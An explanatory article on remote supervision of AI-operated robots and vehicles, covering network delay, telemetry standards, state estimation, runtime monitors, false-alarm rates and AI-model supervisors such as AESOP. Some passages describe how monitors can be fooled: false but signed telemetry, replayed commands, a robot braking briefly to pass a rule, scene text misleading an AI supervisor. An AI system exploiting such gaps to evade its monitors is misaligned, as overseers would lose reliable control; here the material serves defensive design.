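# Remote supervision of AI-operated machines and the security of its network links

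## What a remote supervisor does and how it is connected

In remote supervision, a computer system called the remote supervisor observes a machine over a network and may send it commands. The machine can be a robotaxi, delivery robot, drone, warehouse robot or household robot. Its own AI and control software, called the on-board system, reads the sensors and runs the motors. The remote supervisor depends on telemetry, the data the machine sends about its state and surroundings.

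Operators pay for remote supervision mainly because on-board systems still meet situations they cannot resolve. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) treats remote help as a way to work around the present limits of driving automation. Operators also need a person or program to handle ordinary fleet management, such as noticing that one robot out of two hundred has a flat battery.

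### Supervisory control

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the idea of supervisory control decades before the robotaxi. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, defined it strictly as an arrangement in which a human operator sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it intermittently and receives information from it, while the computer closes the control loop. A control loop is a repeating cycle of measuring, comparing with a target and acting, such as the one a thermostat runs. Closing the loop at the machine means running the whole cycle there, without waiting for the supervisor between cycles.

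The name comes from an analogy with managing people. A supervisor gives staff general directives, and they turn these into detailed actions and report back a summary of the results. Sheridan and Hennessy replaced the staff with a computer and divided the supervisor's work into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary and learning from the outcome. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button while the doors are closing automatically. They also stressed that one supervisor can oversee many machines.

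In the same report, the term also has a looser sense, in which the computer translates an order into detailed motions but gets no immediate feedback on them. The two arrangements can look identical to the supervisor until the network fails. A robot that uses its own sensor feedback to correct its motions can then keep steering around pedestrians, whereas one that only plays out a stored sequence of motions keeps moving without reacting to them.

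The supervisor Sheridan described was a person. Song, Goldberg and Chong (2016), in *Networked Robots*, noted that programmed logic, expert systems and autonomous agents can often take the human operator's place. When they do, both ends of the network are computers, and a person may see only a few of the messages between them.

### The path of one message

A delivery robot on a pavement might come to a fallen branch lying across its way. Its cameras and range sensors produce data many times a second, which the on-board system processes in the stages that Shi and colleagues describe for road vehicles. Perception software locates the robot and identifies the objects around it, and prediction software estimates where those objects will be a moment later. Planning software then chooses a behaviour, a path and a speed, and control software turns the plan into signals for the actuators, the parts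 that produce motion. In this case, the planning software finds no acceptable path, so the robot stops.

The on-board system now assembles a telemetry message containing the robot's identity, the time, its position, its battery charge, a compressed picture of the branch and a request for help. Network software cuts the message into packets. Song and colleagues explain that a packet is a string of bits that usually holds a source address, a destination address, content and a checksum, which is a number the receiver can use to detect accidental damage. The packets go by radio to a mobile-phone mast, then by cable through a series of routers, which forward each packet and keep no record of it. A warehouse robot would more likely use the building's Wi-Fi, and a fixed robot arm would more likely use a cable.

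The route often ends at a message broker, a server that receives messages from machines and forwards them to permitted subscribers. The robot then needs only one connection, however many programs use its data. The remote supervisor subscribes to the robot's messages, and a maintenance database may too. Live video involves a lot of data, so it usually has its own connection.

The supervisor evaluates the message and issues a command, for example to pass the branch on the left, over the grass. The command returns through the broker and the mast. On the robot, the on-board system checks who sent it and whether it is still current, sends it to the planning software, and tests the resulting path against current sensor data. The robot then moves, and the next telemetry message shows the supervisor the result. The robot is therefore controlled by a fast loop on board and a slow loop through the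 network.

Every stage of the slow loop takes time. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems*, a review by Ali, Manzoor and colleagues of research from 2012 to 2026, lists sensing, the uplink, queueing, cloud computation, the downlink and actuation among the sources of delay. A fast radio link shortens only part of this. Song and colleagues give a design figure of under 4 milliseconds for transmission over a fourth-generation mobile link. Robotaxi and driverless-truck companies that a United States senator questioned in February 2026 reported much longer delays, averaging between 100 and at least 300 milliseconds one way (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026).

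### Why balance and braking stay on board

Delay can make a feedback loop unstable, because each correction responds to a situation that has already passed. *Task-level Control for Networked Telerobotics* (O'Brien, 1996) gives the example of a shower with a lag between the tap and the water. The bather feels cold water, turns up the heat, notices no change and turns it up again. Scalding water then arrives, and the bather turns the heat down too far.

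The effect of a delay depends on its length relative to the machine's own speed. O'Brien compares two robots: a 2-second delay is insignificant for one with a time constant (roughly, its response time) of half a minute, but overwhelming for one with a time constant of half a second. To handle the delay, he sent the robot whole tasks, such as touching or following a surface, and left the individual motions to its own controller. He reported effective control under delays more than 40 times the robot's time constant.

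Balancing tolerates very little delay. A two-legged robot with its weight one metre above its feet falls roughly like an upside-down pendulum. A small tilt θ obeys the equation θ″ = (g/h)θ, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and h is the height of the weight. Once the fall is under way, the tilt grows by a factor of about 2.7 every √(h/g) seconds, or 0.32 seconds for this robot. Motional, a robotaxi company, told Senator Markey's office that signals take 300 milliseconds to travel from the vehicle to its remote staff and 80 milliseconds to return. On a link like that, the robot's tilt would more than triple during the 380-millisecond round trip, even if the supervisor computed its answer instantly. The same delay limits remote collision avoidance, because a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than 5 metres before a remote command to brake could reach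 it.

Designers therefore divide the work by time scale. Ali and colleagues place stabilisation in milliseconds, safety supervision in seconds and optimisation in minutes, and conclude that fast safety-critical loops usually need authority at or near the machine. Sahu and Kumar (2026) built a system on this principle, described in *Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions*. A ground rover supervises a mission in which a 14-kilogram drone carries a 1.8-kilogram drone aloft, releases it and later recovers it in mid-air. The rover handles sequencing and navigation supervision, while each drone computes its own attitude and thrust, so trouble on the radio link does not directly upset its flight.

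Seventeen of 20 outdoor trials ended with a successful recovery. The small drone could dock only by using position data that the large one sent by radio, and the designers added redundant links and a prediction program to bridge gaps in that data. On-board control kept the drones stable without the network, but they still needed it to complete the mission.

### Four degrees of remote authority

A supervisor with the least authority only observes. It receives telemetry but cannot change the machine's motion. In the delivery robot's case, the supervisor records that the robot has stopped at a branch.

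The next degree is advice, usually called remote assistance. The supervisor offers information or a suggestion, and the on-board system keeps control and may accept or reject it. For example, the supervisor might tell the system that the dark patch ahead is a shadow, or suggest a path round the branch.

A supervisor can also go beyond advice and order a high-level action, such as an immediate stop, a new route or a return to the depot. The on-board system still works out the steering and braking, but it no longer decides whether to comply. The greatest degree of control is remote driving, in which the supervisor, or a person at a workstation, controls the machine's motion directly and continuously.

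Shi and colleagues distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by the stage at which the vehicle's software uses the incoming information. It is assistance if the information enters at the sensing or planning stage, and driving if the information goes straight to the controllers or actuators. A steering wheel at the remote workstation therefore does not necessarily mean remote driving. In their example, a person turns a wheel to show how to get round an unclear object. This is assistance if the on-board system treats the movement only as a clue about the object.

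Orders are harder to classify, and researchers disagree about them. Shi and colleagues count a remote shutdown of a defective vehicle as assistance, but a 2025 classification they cite puts releases, safe stops and shutdowns in a separate class called "remote intervention". The separate class seems better for security questions because the on-board system can refuse an intruder's advice but not an order to stop, which an intruder could send to a whole fleet.

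Companies give remote staff different degrees of authority. In replies to Senator Markey, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, said its remote staff can offer only information or advice, while Tesla said its robotaxi staff can advise, change a destination, reboot systems and, as a last resort, drive the car at low speed. The ability to refuse advice also helps only if the on-board system can recognise bad advice. A Waymo robotaxi that relied on wrong information from a remote assistant passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, according to the federal investigation that Senator Markey's office cites.

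### Three kinds of supervisor

Conventional software is the simplest kind of supervisor. It applies rules that programmers wrote in advance, such as ordering a robot back to its charger when its battery falls below 20 per cent. Engineers can test these rules before deploying the fleet, and the same telemetry always produces the same result. But the rules cover only the cases the programmers foresaw.

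An AI model can also act as supervisor. For example, it could use a household robot's camera pictures and stated plan to judge whether the robot is about to put a metal tin in the microwave, even if nobody wrote a rule about tins. However, its errors are harder to predict. In June 2026, Shi and colleagues mentioned an automated remote operator for vehicles on public roads only as a possible future concept.

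In the remaining arrangement, software sorts the cases and passes the hard ones to human staff. This is common in robotaxi services, and Senator Markey's office found that all seven companies it questioned rely on remote human workers. Waymo matches each request from a car with an available agent certified for that type of request. Tesla's staff monitor a queue and connect to a car only when internal software assigns it to them. This arrangement lets a small staff support a large fleet. Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty at a time for more than 3,000 vehicles.

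Waymo's agents answer requests from the cars' on-board systems rather than watching the cars. A system sends a request when it is uncertain about a scene, so a scene that it misreads with full confidence may never reach a person. Sheridan and Hennessy had already observed that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything in a complex system, and wanted the system to raise the alert, but it can do so only for problems it detects.

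The three kinds also combine. One fleet may use fixed rules for batteries, a model for camera pictures and people for whatever remains.

### Broken links and false messages

Engineers describe the weaknesses of the connection in a small vocabulary, part of it from networking and part from computer security.

| Term | Meaning | Example with a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | The time a message takes to arrive, one way or for the round trip | A picture of an empty crossing arrives 300 milliseconds late, one way, and a cyclist has meanwhile ridden into view |
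| Packet loss | The share of messages that never arrive | Of 100 position reports from an underpass, 8 vanish |
| Confidentiality | Only permitted parties can read a message | A stranger on the same Wi-Fi cannot view the picture of a customer's front door |
| Integrity | Nobody has altered the message on its way | The address that reaches the robot is the address that the supervisor sent |
| Availability | The service works when someone needs it | The supervisor can still reach the robot when a football crowd fills the phone network |
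| Authentication | Proof of who sent a message | The robot verifies a digital signature before it acts on "unlock the lid" |
| Authorisation | The decision about what an authenticated sender may see or do | A restaurant's genuine account may track the robot but may not reroute it |
| Replay | The reuse of an old, genuine message as if it were new | A thief records Monday's "unlock the lid" and sends it again on Tuesday |

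This list reflects two problems. The first is whether the link works, which depends on latency, packet loss and availability. Improving one can worsen another. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) resends lost packets, so on a crowded network it turns loss into extra delay, as Song and colleagues point out. The User Datagram Protocol (UDP) does not resend them. That suits a stream of position reports, where a new report soon replaces a lost one, but it is a poor way to send a single order to stop unless the sender requests confirmation that it arrived. When the link fails completely, the machine needs a safe fallback that it can carry out on its own.

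The other problem is whether what comes over the link can be trusted. A checksum doesn't protect against an attacker, who can alter the content and compute a new checksum to match. May Mobility, another robotaxi company, requires both ends of a connection to prove their identity with digital certificates, and its system blocks expired or unauthorised commands. An expiry time limits how long an attacker can record a valid command and send it again. It also connects the two problems, because on a slow enough link a genuine command arrives after its expiry time and the robot has to refuse it.

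The machine and the supervisor must each be able to trust what the other sends, because the machine acts on commands and the supervisor acts on telemetry. Authentication verifies only who sent a message, so a delivery robot with mud on its camera can still send a correctly signed but false report that the pavement is clear. The supervisor therefore faces a question that Sheridan and Hennessy gave the human operator in 1984: "Can I trust those warning indicators?"

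## What machines report, and how conventional software checks it

A fleet sends telemetry all day, and most of it describes machines that are working normally, so conventional software checks it first and passes on only the exceptions. The software has to work from reports that omit most of what the sensors measure and are always somewhat out of date.

### Kinds of telemetry

Sensors produce data much faster than a supervisor needs it. *Safety-aware Goal-oriented Semantic Sensing, Communication, and Control for Robotics* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists typical rates of 500 to 1,000 readings a second for the encoders that measure joint angles, 10 to 60 images a second for depth cameras, and 5 to 20 scans a second for lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The on-board system needs these streams to move the machine safely, but a supervisor that only oversees the machine can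 usually work from a summary.

VDA 5050, an interface standard from the German car and machinery industries, defines such a summary for factory and warehouse robots. Its March 2026 version, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), puts most telemetry into one "state" message. The message includes health values such as battery charge and voltage, along with the robot's position, speed, load, remaining route and active errors. The robot sends it at least every 30 seconds and whenever a relevant event occurs, such as a new order, a new error or a change between driving and standing still. An optional second stream carries position and planned path at a higher rate.

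The standard does not include video. *Teleoperating Mobile Robots via VDA 5050* (Wagner, Toenning and colleagues, 2026) adds it for remote driving and estimates the sizes of the standard messages. A state message takes about 522 bytes, plus 75 for each point on the remaining route and 91 for each segment between points. The paper's example video stream is 1280 by 800 pixels at 60 frames per second, with the encoder set to 2,000 kilobits per second. The table shows the calculated data rates for one robot, excluding network protocol overhead.

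| Telemetry | How often | Size of one message | Data rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| State message, with ten route points ahead | Every 30 seconds if nothing happens | About 2,100 bytes | 0.6 kilobits per second |
| Position stream | 10 times a second | About 200 bytes | 16 kilobits per second |
| Compressed video | 60 frames a second | Varies | 2,000 kilobits per second |

Video therefore needs about 125 times the bandwidth of the position stream. Two hundred robots would need 3.2 megabits per second to report their positions and 400 to send video, which is a good reason to request video only from robots in difficulty. Uncompressed, one robot's video would take about 737 megabits per second, so the encoder discards nearly all of the raw data and may lose a small or faint object.

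### How MQTT and ROS 2 carry the messages

VDA 5050 uses Message Queuing Telemetry Transport (MQTT), a protocol built around a message broker. Each message goes to a named topic that programs can subscribe to. Robot 0001 from the manufacturer KIT might publish its state to "vda5050/v3/KIT/0001/state".

MQTT offers several levels of delivery. VDA prescribes the lowest, best effort, for nearly all topics, including state messages and orders. The robot numbers its messages on each topic consecutively, so the receiver can still notice a gap, such as when message 43 follows message 41.

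A robot that loses its network connection cannot report the loss. MQTT solves this with a "last will", a message that the robot leaves with the broker when it connects. The robot and the broker exchange heartbeats, short messages sent at fixed intervals to show that the sender and the link still work. If the heartbeats stop unexpectedly, the broker publishes the last will, which in VDA 5050 reads "CONNECTION_BROKEN". Its timestamp is always out of date because the robot wrote it before the failure. The VDA warns against using the topic that carries this message to judge a robot's health; a robot stuck against a shelf can still send heartbeats.

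ROS 2, an open-source framework for robot software, also uses topics, but its programs normally exchange messages directly, without a central broker. Engineers choose the delivery rules for each topic. In ROS 2's *Quality of Service settings*, the choice between "reliable" and "best effort" delivery is similar to the choice between TCP and UDP. The ready-made profile for sensor data uses best effort with a short queue.

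Two further settings matter to a supervisor. A deadline is the longest expected gap between messages, and the software can raise an event when a publisher misses it. A lifespan is how long a message stays valid before ROS 2 silently drops it. Both are unset by default, and the underlying software usually treats an unset value as infinite. An engineer who keeps the defaults therefore gets no warning when telemetry stops. Mismatched settings can also prevent telemetry from starting. If a supervisor requests reliable delivery from a camera that offers only best effort, ROS 2 does not connect them.

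### How a remote picture goes stale

Network engineers measure staleness with a quantity called the age of information. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, define it as

Δ(t) = t − u(t)

where t is the present time and u(t) is the time stamp on the freshest message that the receiver has. Between messages, the age grows by one second per second. When a newer message arrives, the age falls to the time that message spent on the way, and then it grows again. A graph of it looks like the teeth of a saw. The calculation assumes that both clocks agree. If the robot's clock runs two seconds slow, every message looks two seconds older than it is.

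If messages leave at a regular interval Y and all take the same one-way latency L, the age of the latest data received peaks at L + Y and averages L + Y/2. If a position stream's interval and one-way latency are both 100 milliseconds, the age peaks at 200 milliseconds and averages 150. If a robot with the same latency sends only the compulsory state message every 30 seconds, the peak is 30.1 seconds. At 1.2 metres per second, the robot could travel about 36 metres in that time.

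Irregular messages make the picture older on average, even if their number stays the same. With constant latency L, the average age is L + E[Y²]/(2E[Y]), where Y is the gap between messages and E means the average over many gaps. If the gaps alternate between 1 second and 9 seconds, the average gap is 5 seconds. Regular messages 5 seconds apart would add 2.5 seconds to the latency. The alternating ones add 41/10, or 4.1 seconds, because a randomly chosen moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one.

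Sending more often helps only up to a point. Yates and colleagues explain that a sender who uses the link as fully as possible creates a queue, so that the receiver gets messages that have already grown old while waiting. A simple model shows the size of the effect. Messages leave at random moments and join one queue, and each takes a random time to transmit, S seconds on average. The average age is then

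S × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of time that the link is busy. With S at 0.1 seconds, the average age is 1.10 seconds on a link that is busy 10 per cent of the time, 0.35 seconds at 50 per cent and 1.02 seconds at 90 per cent. A robot on a crowded network can thus give its supervisor a fresher picture by reporting less often. It can also discard old messages from the queue when a new one is ready.

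However, an old report can still be correct, such as a parked robot's position from 30 seconds ago. According to Yates and colleagues, the error in a remote estimate levels off with age in a stable system and grows exponentially in an unstable one.

### Estimating a machine's state when messages go missing

A supervisor that has a model of how the machine moves can predict what has happened since the last message and correct the prediction when the next one arrives. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which also tracks how uncertain the estimate is.

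In the simplest case, a single number x describes the machine, for example the tilt of a robot that is losing its balance. At each time step,

x(next) = a × x(now) + w

where a is the growth factor and w is a random disturbance with variance Q. The robot sends a measurement of x at every step, with a random error of variance R. Let P be the expected squared error of the supervisor's estimate. Predicting one step ahead turns P into a²P + Q, so for a above 1 the uncertainty keeps growing. A measurement that arrives brings P back down to R or less. If the measurement goes missing, P stays at its predicted value and the next step enlarges it again.

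Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, worked out how much loss such an estimate can tolerate. They assumed that each message arrives with probability p, independently of the others. For a above 1, the expected squared error stays bounded only if

p > 1 − 1/a²

Censi (2009) gives a short proof in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*. After j consecutive losses, the squared error has grown roughly in proportion to a²ʲ. The probability that the last j messages were lost and the one before them arrived is p(1 − p)ʲ. Multiplying the two and summing over all j gives the average squared error. Each term in the sum is a²(1 − p) times the previous one, so the sum is finite only if a²(1 − p) is below 1. Rearranging that condition gives the formula.

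For a = 1.25, a² is 1.5625 and 1/a² is 0.64, so more than 36 per cent of the messages must arrive. The estimate is poor even well above that threshold. With Q = 1 and R = 2.5, the values that Sinopoli and colleagues used, the proof gives an upper bound on the average squared error of 2.8 when 90 per cent of messages arrive. The bound rises to 8 at 50 per cent, 26 at 40 per cent and 100 at 37 per cent. The filter must also adapt to the losses. One that always weights new measurements as if the link were perfect needs about 45 per cent of them to arrive.

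The growth factor, a, depends on how often the robot reports. For the two-legged robot whose tilt grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.32 seconds, a is 1.25 if it reports every 71 milliseconds. If it reports only every 0.32 seconds, a is 2.7 and the threshold rises to 86 per cent. More frequent reports therefore make up for a less reliable link, as long as they do not overload it.

The 36 per cent threshold applies to the average squared error, which is dominated by rare long gaps between messages. Censi showed that the expected size of the error, without squaring, stays bounded when more than 1 − 1/a of messages arrive, which is 20 per cent for a = 1.25. Tracking therefore doesn't suddenly fail at 36 per cent, because even below it each message that arrives restores a good estimate for a while. For machines that need several numbers to describe them, 1 − 1/a², with a as the fastest growth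 factor, is in general only a lower bound on the threshold, though it is exact when only one component grows. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010) extended the calculation to a very general class of linear systems.

A more practical weakness is the assumption that losses are independent. If 8 per cent of messages go missing independently, eight losses in a row almost never happen, but a robot that drives through an underpass may lose eight in a row every time. With a = 1.25, those losses make its error grow about sixfold on each trip. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2012) analyses a link that switches at random between good and bad periods, which is closer to how radio behaves.

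On-board systems keep most machines in a fleet stable, unlike a falling robot. For a robot that drifts slightly from its predicted position, a is about 1 and the threshold is zero, so messages arriving at any steady rate, however low, keep the expected squared error finite, although it may still be large. The theorem is therefore more useful as another argument for keeping balance control on board than for ordinary fleet monitoring.

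Prediction can also save bandwidth. *Coupled Control and Wireless World Models for Resilient Remote Robotic Control* (Madushanka, Samarakoon and Bennis, 2026) describes a remote controller trained to predict the robot's behaviour and the quality of the radio link, so that the robot need not send every camera image. In simulation, this reduced transmissions while the robot still navigated well. But predictions can miss unexpected events. If a child steps in front of the robot between two images, the predicted scene will not show the child, so a supervisor should keep predicted values separate from measured ones.

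### Thresholds, geofences and route conflicts

The simplest check compares one number with a limit, for example battery charge with 20 per cent. Some limits come from safety standards. Wu and colleagues cite ISO 3691-4, which restricts a mobile robot to 0.3 metres per second if it cannot detect people. The limit is 1.2 metres per second when there is an obstacle within 500 millimetres to the side, and 0.7 if the clearance ahead is also 500 millimetres or less. A supervisor can check the 0.3 limit from the speed in a VDA 5050 state message, but not the other two, because the message has no field for clearance.

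The robot also does some of the checking and reports the result. VDA sorts errors into four levels. A robot with a "warning" or "urgent" error may carry on, one with a "critical" error must stop driving but can take a new order, and one with a "fatal" error needs a person to intervene. A robot that loses track of its position has a fatal error.

A geofence is a boundary on the map that a machine must not cross, or may cross only with permission. To test whether a position is inside a zone, software can draw a straight line from it in any direction and count how many times the line crosses the zone's boundary. If the number is odd, the position is inside. The robot's size also matters, so for some zones VDA applies the rule to the outline of the robot and its load.

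The age of the position report limits how well a remote check works. A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second may be 24 centimetres beyond its reported position if the report is 200 milliseconds old, and 36 metres beyond it if the report is 30 seconds old. Unless the forbidden zone is widened by that distance, a remote check will detect some violations late. VDA 5050 avoids the problem by having the zones sent to the robot, which checks them itself and reports a critical error if it enters a blocked one. For a "release" zone, such as a narrow aisle, the robot must request access and wait, and it stays out if no answer comes in time.

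The remote supervisor is well suited to finding conflicts between routes, because no single robot has all the plans. Under VDA 5050, robots that plan their own paths share them, with estimated arrival times for the nearer points. The supervisor looks for pairs of robots that would occupy the same place at the same time. For example, if one robot will block a crossing from second 12 to second 15 and another will arrive at second 14, one of them has to wait. Two hundred robots form 19,900 pairs, which a computer can check easily if it first rules out pairs whose robots are in different parts of the building.

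Waiting can cause a deadlock, for example when robot A waits for B, B waits for C, and C waits for A. The supervisor can detect this by following the chain of waiting robots and checking whether it leads back to the first one. VDA lists this as a task of the fleet software but leaves the method to the manufacturer.

### Rules over time

Many safety requirements concern a sequence of events. A robot near a person does not have to be slow at the instant the person appears, but it must slow down soon afterwards. Signal temporal logic, which the computer scientists Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, expresses such requirements precisely enough for a program to check. One rule might read:

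G[0,6] ( d < 2 → F[0,2] ( v ≤ 0.3 ) )

- d is the distance to the nearest person in metres, and v is the robot's speed in metres per second.
- G[0,6] means "at every moment from 0 to 6 seconds". G stands for "globally".
- The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true as well".
- F[0,2] means "at some moment within the next 2 seconds". F stands for "in the future".

In words, whenever a person is closer than 2 metres, the robot must slow to 0.3 metres per second or less within 2 seconds. A runtime monitor is a program that checks such rules while the machine operates. Here is a short trace with one report per second.

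| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d (m) | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| v (m/s) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The person is closer than 2 metres at seconds 2, 3 and 4. For second 2, the monitor checks the speeds at seconds 2, 3 and 4, which are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. The last is low enough, so the rule holds at second 2. That same speed satisfies the rule for seconds 3 and 4. The rule also holds at all other times because its left side is false, so the trace passes.

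If the speed at second 4 were 0.5, the three speeds checked for second 2 would all be too high and the trace would fail. The monitor could not detect this failure before second 4, because until then the robot still had time to slow down. Rules with a time window therefore add a delay in detecting violations, on top of the age of the telemetry.

Monitors can also compute the margin by which a robot meets or breaks a rule, instead of just a yes or no. In the original trace, the robot's lowest speed is 0.1 metres per second below the limit, and in the altered one it is 0.2 above. A margin that shrinks over many trips can reveal worn brakes before the robot breaks any rule.

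Packet loss can leave the monitor with too little data for a verdict. Suppose the report for second 4 of the original trace goes missing. The monitor then has only the speeds 1.0 and 0.6 for second 2, which are not enough to decide. If it fills the gap with the last known speed, 0.6, it raises a false alarm. In other cases, filling the gap this way would hide a real violation. To avoid both errors, the monitor needs a third verdict, "unknown", and a rule for handling it.

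### What a passed check guarantees

If the telemetry is accurate and complete and the monitor works correctly, a pass guarantees that the machine satisfied the rule during the period examined, but not that it will continue to do so. This guarantee holds even if nobody understands the AI that drives the machine, because the monitor checks only behaviour.

It also does not cover what the rule's writer intended but left out. The rule above requires one slow moment within 2 seconds, so a robot that brakes briefly every 2 seconds and speeds up in between would pass, even while circling a frightened customer. To exclude that, the rule would have to require the robot to stay slow for as long as the person is near.

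The data can also be wrong. The distance d comes from the robot's own perception software. If that software does not recognise a person lying on the floor, it may report the nearest person as 5 metres away, and the rule would then require nothing of the robot. The monitor would find that the robot behaved properly, because it checks behaviour only against the scene the robot perceived. Comparing the report with data from an independent sensor would help detect both such errors and deliberately false telemetry.

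Most importantly, a rule-based monitor cannot detect hazards for which nobody wrote a rule. A warehouse robot carrying a leaking drum of solvent could spread flammable liquid across the building and still pass every check, because it is on its approved route, within the speed limit and fully charged. Engineers can add a rule about leaks after the first incident, but they cannot list every possible hazard. Learned monitors may recognise some of the unlisted ones.

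### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a good check becomes troublesome when software applies it often enough. Take 3,000 machines, about the size of Waymo's fleet, and check each once a minute. Suppose the check wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1 per cent of the occasions when nothing is wrong. For a single machine this looks excellent, with one false alarm in about 17 hours. For the fleet, the sum is

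3,000 × 60 × 0.001 = 180 false alarms an hour

If two real faults occur each hour and the check catches both, staff receive 182 alarms an hour, or about one every 20 seconds. Only about 1 per cent of these are real. At one minute per alarm, handling them would occupy three people full time.

The check catches every fault and is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but most of its alarms are false because real faults are rare. In an hour, 180,000 checks produce about 180 false alarms and only two real ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 90,000 checks. Using twenty rules of the same quality, with independent errors, would raise the number of false alarms to 3,600 an hour.

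### Reducing the number of alarms

The usual first remedy is a persistence test, which raises an alarm only if the check fails several times in a row. If errors were independent, two failures in a row would happen by chance once in a million, and the 180 false alarms an hour would drop to 0.18. About 92 per cent of alarms would then be real. But errors are often not independent. Mud on a sensor, for example, is still there a minute later. If half of all false alarms repeat at the next check, 90 an hour remain and only about 2 per cent of alarms are real.

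The persistence test also takes time. Waiting a minute for a second check is acceptable for a battery that drains over hours, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than 800 metres in that minute. Checking three successive reports from a position stream adds only 0.2 seconds, but reports so close together are likely to share the same error. The test also misses any real fault that ends before the second check.

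Another remedy is to require agreement between different signals. A jammed wheel should raise the motor current and lower the speed, whereas a faulty current sensor would show only the rise in current. Checking both adds no delay if the two values arrive in the same message, but it misses more faults. If each signal independently reveals 90 per cent of jams, requiring both detects only 81 per cent.

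Software can also group alarms that probably share a cause. When a Wi-Fi access point fails and 40 robots stop reporting, staff need one alarm about the access point rather than 40 about the robots. The software has to wait a few seconds to determine which alarms belong together. It may also group in a robot that stopped reporting for a different reason, such as a battery fire.

Ranking alarms puts the most serious first but does not reduce their number. The lowest-ranked alarms then wait longest, and staff may never reach them on a busy day, so a real fault with a low rank can wait longer than it would in an unsorted queue. VDA gives a dirty lidar scanner as an example of a "warning", the lowest level, because the robot can keep working and the problem may resolve itself. But a dirty scanner can also make the robot miss a person, and the robot then does not raise the more serious alarm that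 should follow.

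## Supervision by another AI model

The main reason to use an AI model as a supervisor is that it can often recognise a danger that no rule covers, such as the warehouse robot's leaking drum, because it has learned from large amounts of text and pictures. It can also consider context that would be hard to put into a rule. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone about to land on a pad strewn with burning debris. The drone's position and speed are within their limits and it can land there, so the hazard does not show up in any measured value.

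An AI supervisor takes longer than a rule-based check to produce a result and may overlook the same hazards as the AI it supervises, which limits how much safety it adds.

### Internal signals and camera images

The AI that controls a robot arm or household robot is often a policy, a learned program that converts camera images and an instruction into movements. A monitor can use the policy's internal signals or an outside view of the scene.

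In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that uses the policy's internal signals. A small neural network takes the list of numbers from which the policy computes each action and turns these lists into a failure score between 0 and 1. The training data show only whether each run succeeded, although most movements in a failed run are normal. Training therefore pushes the highest score in each failed run above the highest score in a successful one, so the network can find the moments that indicate failure without anyone having marked them.

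A monitor with an outside view is often a vision-language model, which accepts images and text and answers in text. Park and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated tabletop tasks. Their own monitor took 0.001 seconds per step and reached a balanced accuracy of 84 per cent, while a vision-language model took 2.3 seconds and reached 71 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that a monitor flags and the share of successful runs that it does not flag, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The comparison put the vision-language model at a disadvantage because it worked from a prompt alone, with no extra training on robot failures, and because flagging a single frame counted as an alarm for the whole run.

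Internal signals use less bandwidth than video. A list of 1,024 numbers at two bytes each, sent ten times a second, takes about 164 kilobits per second, about a twelfth of the 2,000 kilobits per second that a compressed video stream might need. But a monitor that relies on these signals works with only one policy, and the policy's manufacturer has to allow access to them. The signals also limit what the monitor can detect. If the policy's internal numbers are the same for a full glass and an empty one, the monitor cannot tell the two apart either.

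An outside monitor can supervise machines from several manufacturers and respond to objects that the policy ignores. However, content in the scene, such as printed text or a picture of an object, can mislead an AI supervisor.

### AESOP: a fast check, a slow check and a planner

Sinha and colleagues designed AESOP to account for the slowness of large models. A fast check runs all the time, and a slow one runs only when the fast one raises an alarm. Until the slow check finishes, a planner keeps more than one course of action available to the machine.

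The fast check starts with a text description of the camera image, which an object detector supplies. A small language model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Descriptions with similar meanings give arrows that point in similar directions. For two embeddings a and b, the cosine similarity

(a · b) / (|a| |b|)

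is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Before the machine goes into service, engineers store the embeddings of many ordinary scenes. In the simplest version, the anomaly score of a new scene is minus its similarity to the closest stored one, so an unfamiliar scene gets a higher score.

The software sets the alarm threshold using the ordinary scenes. If there are 1,000 of them, it scores each one against the other 999 and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile, the value that 950 of the scores do not exceed. About 5 per cent of ordinary scenes will then raise an alarm. That would be far too many if an alarm stopped the machine, but here it only starts the slow check.

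The slow check sends the description to a large language model, together with the task and a numbered list of possible responses. For a delivery drone, the responses might be to land in a car park or in a field. The model returns the number of one response, or 0 if the anomaly is harmless and the drone can carry on.

The difficulty is that a good option may disappear while the model is still computing. A drone that continues at full speed may fly past the field. AESOP's planner prevents this by calculating several plans at every time step: one for the normal task and one for each recovery option, all reaching T steps ahead. It imposes two conditions on them:

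- All plans begin with the same first movement, so the drone can still switch to a recovery plan at the next step.
- All recovery plans share the same movements for the first K steps, where K is the longest time that the answer may take.

After an alarm, the drone carries out the part shared by both plans, so it can still reach either the car park or the field when the answer arrives. It usually slows down, because a slower drone has more options.

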